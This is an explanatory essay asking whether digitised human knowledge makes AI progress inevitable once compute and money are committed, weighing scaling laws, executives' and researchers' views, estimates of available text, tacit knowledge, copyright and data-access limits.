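# Does the digitisation of human knowledge make AI progress inevitable once compute and money are committed?

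## What is the argument, and who holds it?

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has come from large language models, programs that learn to produce text and computer code from enormous collections of writing. Developers have improved them largely by using more data and more computing power, or compute, for each new model. Some researchers and executives conclude that AI will keep getting more capable for as long as somebody pays for compute. They think the hard part is over because most of what people know is already on computers, along with the methods and software for building AI, and all of it costs almost nothing to copy. Critics reply that usable data is finite and that each further gain costs more than the last, so progress could slow or stop however much anyone spends.

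### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It has a large set of parameters, numbers that start at random values and are adjusted by training. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text and has the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. The program compares this prediction with the token that did come next and calculates the loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. A large store of digital writing is so useful to this method because the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody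 has to mark them.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern explained how practice at guessing the next word could produce something cleverer than the suggestions on a phone keyboard. He described a series of stages, measured in bits of error per character of text. A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common and where the spaces fall reduces that to around 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense.

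After that the gains get smaller, and on Gwern's account each further tenth of a bit is harder to gain than the one before. A model that always matches "Janelle" with "she" beats one that picks the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. A good model is only a fraction of a bit worse, but closing that gap involves grasping causality, using common sense and keeping track of which characters are dead. He infers that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand what a person understands.

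Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model works on a problem, possibly for thousands of steps. A grader scores the finished solution, and the training program uses that score as the signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from a long task until it has produced an answer.

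Developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when an automatic check can do the grading, as with a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass tests. It needs RL environments, each consisting of a task, the software setting in which the model attempts it, and the check that scores the attempt. Somebody has to build these environments, and Sutskever told Patel he had heard that all the companies have teams doing so. He pointed out that nobody had to think about which data to use in pretraining, because developers used all of it.

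### The premises and the conclusions

The argument has five premises.

1. The training data exist in digital form.
2. People have written down the best practices for building AI, and others can copy them.
3. The tools are software.
4. Performance rises predictably with data and compute.
5. Companies, investors or governments will supply the compute and the money.

Some people predict that the money will come and AI will progress as a result, while others say only that AI will progress if the money comes. The second claim is easier to defend, but on its own it is not a prediction that AI will progress.

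The argument also rests on an assumption that isn't in the list. By copying the best practices, a company can at most match today's models. To go beyond them, either existing methods must be good enough when given more data and compute, or people must keep inventing better ones, which digitisation does not guarantee. Much of the disagreement between the people below is about this assumption.

How strong the premises must be depends on the conclusion. Someone might conclude only that AI will keep improving to some extent, or that it will keep improving at the present pace, or that it will keep improving until it matches people at everything.

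| Premise | Needed for some gains | Needed for the present pace | Needed for human level at everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital data | Enough for the next model | A supply that grows along with the models | Records of every human skill, or substitutes for them |
| Copyable know-how | Developers keep what they already know | New methods keep arriving as fast as they have so far | Methods with no ceiling below human level |
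| Software tools | The tools that exist | The tools that exist, and improvements to them | Tools that also reach work done away from a computer |
| Predictable performance | The curve has not gone flat | The curve keeps its slope | The curve holds for every skill, including those that are hard to grade |
| Compute and money | A modest increase | Growth by a similar factor every year | Enough to cover the remaining distance, whatever it is |

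The claim that AI will improve somewhat further requires very little. A company that already has the data, staff and software needs only a somewhat larger computer, provided that more compute still improves results. The claim that progress will continue at its present pace requires every input that has been growing to keep growing. The claim that AI will reach human level at everything isn't simply a stronger version of the claim about pace, because progress could keep its speed for five more years and then stop short of human level, or slow greatly and still get there eventually.

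### From scanned books to GPT-3

The idea that a copy of human knowledge might amount to a kind of mind is older than language models. H. G. Wells predicted in *World Brain* (1938) that the whole of human memory would become accessible to every individual, with exact copies in Peru, China, Iceland or anywhere else that seemed safe. The historian George Dyson (2005), in *Turing's Cathedral*, recalled that prophecy after visiting Google, which was scanning books. One of his hosts told him, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." This suggests that someone at Google had the idea fifteen years before GPT-3, though Dyson doesn't name the host, and a remark made after a talk doesn't establish that the company planned it.

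Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, made a similar claim about engineering in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Their best evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation, where simple statistical models with a lot of data had beaten more elaborate models with less. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection of one million English words, with a trillion-word corpus that Google had released in 2006. Google's corpus came from unfiltered web pages and was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they judged that its size outweighed these flaws. They also cited an experiment by James Hays and Alexei Efros, whose program filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

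Halevy and colleagues' explanation of why translation and transcription advanced first is a reason for caution about the broader argument. People translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, so examples had already accumulated. For tasks that leave no such record, skilled people have to annotate examples by hand, which Halevy and colleagues called slow and expensive. Although all three were enthusiastic about data, in 2009 they still regarded the method as missing. They thought the trillion-word corpus could be the basis of a complete model of certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

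Eleven years later, GPT-3 looked to many people like the method. It had over a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern said he had expected the benefits of scale to be fading by around 100 billion parameters. They were not, and he took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. On this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to the Google laboratory DeepMind, in which each component of intelligence also improves with size, but researchers must first invent the components one by one.

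The digitisation argument needs the strong version, or something close to it. On the weak one, money and data sit waiting for ideas.

Gwern also explained why he had once doubted that pretraining would get anywhere. It might have needed more text than exists, since ordinary writing contains only faint evidence of subtle things like logical reasoning. Models might have used all their capacity on surface facts, or the architecture might have been wrong. He thought GPT-3 had largely answered these worries, but one result like that can show only that they were not a problem at GPT-3's size. When he extended the curve by another thousandfold increase in compute, the predicted loss fell from about 1.73 to about 1.24, but he said he did not know what new abilities that would bring. The curve predicts loss, and at least in 2020 nobody had a formula for converting loss into skills.

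### Altman and Amodei

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the most compact recent version of the argument in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025). His first observation was that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he mainly meant data and compute, including the compute a model uses when it answers. He wrote that it appears one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". His second observation was that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which leads to much more use. His third was that the economic value of a steady rise in intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

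The logarithm deserves a closer look. Write the first observation as

I ≈ k · log₁₀(R)

where I is intelligence, R is resources and k is a constant. Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds k. Going from 10 to 100 adds another k, at ten times the cost. The nine extra units that bought the whole of the first step would, at a level of 100, buy only about 0.04k. So diminishing returns, which critics raise as an objection, are already part of Altman's own statement.

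On this formula, any increase in resources brings some gain, but a constant pace of progress requires resources to multiply by the same factor every year. The formula sets no ceiling on intelligence, so it doesn't rule out reaching human level at everything. If that level were five steps up, though, reaching it would take 100,000 times the present resources, and nobody knows how many steps it is. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third observation, because investors will keep multiplying their spending only if each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last. The post offers no evidence for that, but it does support its claim about falling prices with a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

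Altman claimed that the hard part is over in a June 2025 post, *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He was more cautious in a 2026 appearance at Stanford. He called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", but also said the models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that require good judgement, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the critic Gary Marcus quotes him betting that researchers will find another architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer, the design behind current models. Marcus reads this as a retreat, but the quoted words don't show one, since a person can expect a better architecture and still expect the present one to improve.

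Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has gone further than Altman. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the company had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models can go. He said they can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at human level across many or all fields.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, traces his version to a document he wrote in 2017 under the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. Clever techniques matter little, on this hypothesis, and about seven things matter a lot:

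- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data and the breadth of its distribution
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a set goal
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counted as the sixth and seventh and which keep the arithmetic numerically stable

Two of the seven items concern data, and Amodei said that its breadth matters as well as its quantity. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalise to other kinds of text, and that this began to change only with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sweep of the web. He expects broader training to have the same effect in reinforcement learning, where developers started with competition mathematics and have been moving on to code and many other tasks. He told Patel that results in reinforcement learning rise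 with the logarithm of training time, just as they do in pretraining. Patel objected that reinforcement learning has no public scaling law. Amodei could cite other companies' published results on mathematics contests, but for the wider range of tasks he was relying on Anthropic's own results, which outsiders can't check.

Even so, Amodei did not claim certainty. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about events that would disrupt the supply of compute, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half was about tasks that no one can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, because progress on checkable tasks might not fully carry over to them. So one of the argument's most confident advocates has doubts about two of its five premises,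 and "inevitable" is stronger than his own estimate supports. Amodei and Altman also run companies that must raise very large sums to build the next model. That is a reason to want evidence from other people, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Sutskever's objection

Sutskever helped to create the approach that he now thinks is running out. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he told the audience that "we have but one internet", The Decoder reported. He argued that compute keeps growing while data does not, and compared training data to fossil fuel. The comparison is imperfect because data files, unlike oil, can be copied for free, but The Decoder suggested that he was concerned with the knowledge a system can extract from them. If so, this is a good objection to a loose form of the digitisation argument, because a thousand copies of an encyclopedia contain no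 more knowledge than one.

In the same talk he named three possible ways forward: AI agents, synthetic data (training data that a model produces), and more compute when a model answers.

By November 2025 he had a broader diagnosis. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and that 2020 to 2025, roughly, was an age of scaling. Companies loved scaling, he said, because combining more compute with more data produced a better model, which made it a low-risk way to invest. But the data was now "very clearly finite" and the computers were already huge. He thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything, so the field was back to an age of research, "just with big computers".

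His main complaint is that models generalise poorly, meaning they struggle to apply what they have learned to new situations. He compared a current model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Patel agreed with him that the second would have the better career. People learn to drive in about ten hours, and they learn mathematics and coding from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, though evolution can hardly have prepared them for either subject. People therefore have better sample efficiency, which means they need less data to reach a given level of skill. Amodei accepts this difference and finds it puzzling, but guesses that it probably doesn't matter, because a trained model adapts well to whatever it is given.

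If Sutskever is right, money contributes less to AI progress than the argument's supporters suppose. He told Patel that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, so neither idea took much compute to develop. Patel answered that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever has an interest here too, since his company has raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, to pursue methods it has not disclosed.

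He still expects progress. He said current methods "will go some distance and then peter out", then added that they will keep improving but won't learn as people do. He thinks someone can build a system that does, since people are proof that it is possible, and he put it 5 to 20 years away. That range includes Amodei's ten years, although they were not describing exactly the same system. They disagree less about the date than about whether today's methods, with more data and compute, are enough to get there.

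## How much of what people know is in digital form?

The argument's first premise is that the training data exist in digital form. This premise sounds strongest if it means that computers already store almost everything anyone knows. Nobody can check that directly because knowledge has no unit, but text can be counted, and several people have tried to count it.

### Web pages, books, private messages and speech

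Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the size of the web for the research institute Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) covers nearly everything else, though its estimates are intended only to be the right order of magnitude. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Kind of record | Estimated tokens | Who estimated it |
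|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 510 trillion (range 130 to 2,100 trillion) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| The whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach | 3,100 trillion (range 1,900 to 5,200 trillion) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Every book ever published | 21 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Books Google had scanned by 2019 | 4.8 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Archives of letters, ledgers and case files | No sound estimate | |
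| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Health records, company files and machine logs | No sound estimate | |
| Everything people have said or written since 1800 | 4,000,000 trillion | Educating Silicon |

All books together come to about 4% of the text in Google's index, if the blog is right to assume 180 million titles of 90,000 words each. The number of titles builds on Google's 2010 count of 129,864,880, which Weintraub reported in *Google counts 130 million products to sell (books)* (2010). The assumed length, about 120,000 tokens, may be too low. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a Harvard Library collection whose 983,000 volumes hold 217 billion tokens, or about 221,000 each. At that average length, all books would come to about 40 trillion tokens, still less than a tenth of the indexed web.

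Google has scanned only a minority of published books. It had scanned 12 million by 2010 and planned to finish the rest within a decade, according to Computerworld's *Google 129 million different books been published*. By 2019 it had reached 40 million, under a quarter of all titles, and Educating Silicon reports that Google no longer scans much. Anna's Archive, an unauthorised online library, has 31 million books, some of which Google must also have. Even with no overlap, the two collections would contain only about 40% of all titles.

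A scan does not automatically become training data. Harvard needed Google's help to retrieve its scanned volumes and make their release possible, according to the acknowledgements of *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025). Archives are further behind in digitisation. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages of paper records and has been working towards 500 million digitised pages, under 4% of the total.

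Private messages contain many times more text than books, but the figures are rough estimates. For email, Educating Silicon started from about 350 billion messages a day, removed 85% as spam and three quarters of the rest as duplicates sent to several people, then assumed 50 words in each. A different guess at any step would change the result substantially. The average WhatsApp message has fewer than six words, so a trillion tokens of chat probably contain far less knowledge than a trillion tokens of textbooks.

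By the same blog's estimate, people have said and written roughly 800 times as much since 1800 as the whole web, stored email and stored messages now contain. Most of that was small talk, and people later wrote down some of the best of it, but what was lost also includes a great deal of explanation given at workbenches and hospital beds.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is never put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Philosophers and economists now use "tacit knowledge" to mean knowledge that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to. Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the side they are falling to, and for a given tilt the curvature of the turn must be inversely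 proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it is not enough to keep a beginner upright.

In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr described a similar gap in the work of technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. Under the procedure in the company's manuals, a technician was to read the error code, run a series of tests in order and replace whatever part the tests pointed to. This worked for faults the designers had foreseen, but old machines in busy offices developed others, which the technicians handled in ways the manuals left out. They questioned the people who used the machine, considered its history, and swapped stories with colleagues about similar breakdowns until they had an explanation that fitted. Someone who learned the job only from the manuals would have learned something rather different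 from what the technicians did.

In the 1990s Xerox built a database called Eureka, where technicians could write down tips for each other. So some of their knowledge had been unwritten only because nobody had collected it. A technician's sense of when a customer's account of a fault is unreliable would be harder to write down.

Models can sometimes learn tacit knowledge, though. Most native speakers of English can't state the rules that govern the order of adjectives, yet language models follow those rules well because they learned from text full of examples. Whether using a skill leaves a detailed record therefore matters more than whether people can explain it. Translation leaves such a record, which is how Halevy and colleagues explained the early success of machine translation. A repair, by contrast, may leave only a part number and a time, with nothing about how the technician diagnosed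 the fault.

This gap barely weakens the claim that AI will improve somewhat further, since there is plenty of recorded skill to learn from. It is a much bigger problem for the claim that AI will match people at everything, because some of the unrecorded skills would have to come from new recordings, a model's own practice, or better generalisation.

### What only the person on the spot knows

The journalist Timothy Lee made a different objection in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He argued that a training set's value depends on the knowledge it contains, and that more text may add very little. Suppose a physics student reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading 200 wouldn't give her a superhuman grasp of physics, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows.

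Lee also points out that knowledge is not fungible, meaning that one piece can't stand in for another. The same computer chips can work on any problem, but knowledge of French literature won't help anyone design a rocket. Much of the knowledge with economic value is also local, held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. He takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the facts they needed were scattered across the economy. Hayek thought a market could let the "man on the spot" act on what he knew. A shop manager, for example, may know which supplier is always late in December, a fact that isn't in books on logistics.

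This is a good reply to anyone who expects enough general text to produce expertise in every trade. It is a weaker reply to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, which expects AI to take a slower route, becoming expert in thousands of specific fields by learning from each field's own data once people are using it widely. Some of that data is already arriving, since people send ChatGPT around 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Lee himself thinks AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. He disagrees mainly about how fast that will happen and whether one system would do it all. If he is right, AI would spread unevenly, at a speed that depends partly on whether rocket companies and hospitals choose to share their data.

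### The imbalance between languages

Even published knowledge is recorded unevenly across languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English. The figure comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites rather than the amount of text on them, so a site with ten pages counts as much as one with a million.

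Other counts of Chinese are far higher. *What languages does the web speak?*, a commercial crawler's survey, found Chinese on roughly 10% of sites. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Chinese at 19% of all web pages, close to English at 20%, but at under 3% on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI partly estimated these numbers, and it warns that rankings of popular sites favour European languages. The estimates vary too widely for 1.3% to be a good guide to how much Chinese text exists.

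The bias towards English in training data is better established. Educating Silicon estimates that English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind many training sets, and Common Crawl itself refers to the "overrepresentation of English-language content". Some smaller languages are better represented online than some very large ones. W3Techs finds Danish on 0.4% of websites and Bengali on 0.1%, although Bengali has about forty times as many speakers.

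A lot of Chinese writing is digital but sits inside apps. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. The microblogging site Weibo alone may hold 38 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as X, according to Educating Silicon. La Nación's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* describes China's data as split into silos owned by separate companies and public bodies.

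China is trying to fill the gap. In June 2026 its National Data Administration published a draft plan for validated datasets in fields such as manufacturing, farming, energy, finance and healthcare by 2028, according to Jiang's *The world faces an AI data crunch* (2026). The plan also covers robots, self-driving vehicles and biomanufacturing. By the end of that month, the country had about 120,000 such datasets totalling 1,565 petabytes, according to the administration's figures in Global Times' *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*. Most of this can't be text, because at four bytes per token, the average that Villalobos and colleagues use, 1,565 petabytes of text would be more than a hundred times their estimate for the whole web. The effort suggests that Chinese officials don't think the records that factories, farms and hospitals already keep are ready for training.

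### Digital but out of reach

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. A site's owner can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains. C4, a popular training set that Google made from Common Crawl, includes text from many of these domains. Between 2023 and 2024, site owners closed off at least 5% of all the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4.

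Site owners have since gained easier ways to refuse AI crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking them by default for new customers. OpenMined reports that heavy crawling has knocked some sites offline, and that indiscriminate blocking also shuts out archivists and researchers. Still, robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore, and blocking a crawler doesn't delete copies it has already made. These measures mainly make new writing harder to get for developers who respect the request.

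Price can also keep public documents out of a training set. US federal court records come to about 2.7 trillion tokens, and anyone may read them online for 10 cents a page. Educating Silicon estimates that downloading them all would cost about $1 billion.

A developer who wants to avoid any legal doubt has much less text to use. Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from the French company PleIAs, has about 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what Meta used for Llama 3. Willison (2024) said it appeared to be the largest collection of its kind. Publishers can also agree to provide text, as Dutch news publishers did for the language model GPT-NL, according to Silicon Canals.

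Copyright affects books most of all. About 20% of the world's books were in the public domain in 2010, according to a Google estimate reported by Computerworld, and most of the rest were out of print but still in copyright. In June 2025 William Alsup, a US federal judge, held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. He held that scanning printed books it had bought was also fair use, but not keeping a library of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* says that this and other cases led to some of the largest copyright settlements ever.

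Other judges have put more weight on harm to the market. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case the same month, but wrote that authors with better evidence of lost sales would often win. In February 2025 Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a competing search tool.

In the European Union, by contrast, a 2019 directive allows companies to mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them, and that the mining exception didn't cover this. All these rulings came from courts of first instance and could be overturned on appeal. Alsup's ruling helps the digitisation argument most, because it would let a company with enough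 money turn printed books into training data without permission.

### Has AI used only a tiny part of the world's data?

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for learning from private data, thinks claims of data scarcity are mistaken. It estimates that people have trained, tested and used AI on "less than .01% of all data". *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the case at greater length. The two sources are not independent, since OpenMined's announcement presents the essay as its latest publication.

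In their essay, Trask and Strahm took the largest training set they could find, the 30 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth. At six bytes per token, that is 180 terabytes, which they compared with the 180 zettabytes that they say the world has digitised. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is a billion to one, a thousand times larger than the essay's title claims.

The essay's figure of 180 zettabytes is probably a poor measure of how much knowledge is in digital form. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by the market-research firm IDC, which put the data "created, captured, or replicated" worldwide in a year at 33 zettabytes and did not separate text from images or video. IDC's forecast for 2025 was 175 zettabytes, so the essay's figure probably belongs to the same series. If so, it measures one year's output, counts copies as well as originals,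 and consists mostly of things other than writing. An hour of high-definition video takes up as many bytes as several thousand novels, and a sensor that logs the same temperature every second produces a lot of data that contains hardly any knowledge.

On these rough estimates, the whole web, stored email and stored instant messages come to about 5,000 trillion tokens, or 20 petabytes at four bytes each. That is about one nine-millionth of 180 zettabytes, but around 165 times the training set for Llama 4 Behemoth. Company files and health records would add to it, but even if they held ten times as much text as all the world's email, the total would be 500 to 600 times that training set. So there is a lot of unused text, but far less than a million times what developers already use.

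Digital data other than text can also be useful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens and its images to 300 trillion. Developers do train on such material. For example, Thinking Machines Lab trained its open-weight model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026).

Byte counts mean little without a definition of what is being counted. China used 199.48 exabytes of data to train and run AI in 2025, according to an official figure in People's Daily Online's *中国2025年のAIトレーニング・推論用データ量、42.86％増加* (2026). That is about 0.1% of 180 zettabytes. One country in one year would have used more than ten times the share that OpenMined gives for all AI so far, so the two figures can't measure the same thing.

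OpenMined's case is stronger when it rests on quality. IFP's essay points out that hospitals, banks and factories check their records because they depend on them, so even a small part of them could be very valuable for specialised AI. A hospital's record of which patients recovered after which treatment may contain facts that appear nowhere on the web. But Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* says that private data such as instant messages is unlikely to be used at scale, because there are legal obstacles and the data is spread over several platforms.

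Trask and Strahm call this a problem of access, not scarcity, and propose attribution-based control. Each data owner would train a separate part of a model, decide which predictions that part may support, and could earn money each time someone used it. They want the US government to fund the system's development, and they say engineers have yet to assemble the components. Until someone does, a company that wants these records has to persuade each owner to hand them over.

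## How do data and compute turn into capability?

The amount a company should pay for hospital records or other data depends on how much the data would improve its model. Developers estimate this improvement with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a model they can afford to train only once. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), these curves are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small models to predict the loss of much larger ones.

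### The Chinchilla formula

The formula behind most later work comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These losses are per token and use natural logarithms, so they aren't comparable with Gwern's bits per character.

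E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Text is partly unpredictable, since nobody can know for certain which word follows "my favourite colour is", and no amount of training removes that. The model-size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters to represent the patterns in text. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove.

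Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the approximation gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

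A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow at the same rate, so each should increase about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase in compute. Their results work out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

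Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on DeepMind's own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on all 19 text collections they compared, and researchers have since called the formula the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier advice that model size should grow faster than data partly to a training setting that Kaplan's team had kept the same in every run. That setting made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was.

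The constants in the 2022 paper also turned out to be wrong, although its advice held up. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart by decoding the colours of its dots, then refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and the 2022 paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

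*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to parameters that is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio stays constant as compute grows only if α and β are equal, as they nearly are in the re-estimate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Companies also pay each time someone uses a model, so many train a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule suggests. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), this is the better use of compute once a model answers each question several times. It also requires more text for a model of a given size, which makes a shortage of text more pressing.

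### What happens if the data stops growing?

Suppose D is fixed and a developer with unlimited money makes N larger and larger. The model-size term goes to zero and the data term stays where it was, so the loss can never fall below

E + B/D^β

How much this matters depends on the constants. The table gives the data term at 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3, and at twenty times that number. The last row uses constants from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which made a separate fit to the C4 web collection with α and β set equal.

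| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens | Gain from twenty times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| Original, unrounded | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| C4 fit | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

The re-estimated constants imply that limiting training data to 15 trillion tokens raises a model's loss by less than half as much as the original constants suggest. A fit to different training runs, on the C4 dataset, gives nearly the same result. This weakens the argument that AI must stall when the text runs out.

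The re-estimate also raises E from 1.69 to 1.82. If it is right, a perfect predictor would do worse than Hoffmann's team thought, and less of the present loss can be removed by any means. Nobody can observe E directly. The two estimates differ by 0.13, more than any data term in the table, and the standard error on the newer one is 0.03, about as large as its data term at 15 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of how much improvement is still possible.

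A limit on data would slow progress well before stopping it. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and is close to the best split of that compute between parameters and data under the re-estimated constants. The next table shows how reducible loss changes as compute grows from that point, with the data fixed and with the data growing at the best rate.

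| Compute | Reducible loss, data fixed | Reducible loss, data growing | Tokens needed if data grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.064 | 0.064 | 15 trillion |
| 10 times | 0.046 | 0.042 | 46 trillion |
| 100 times | 0.038 | 0.028 | 140 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 0.035 | 0.019 | 430 trillion |
| Without limit | 0.032 | 0 | Without limit |

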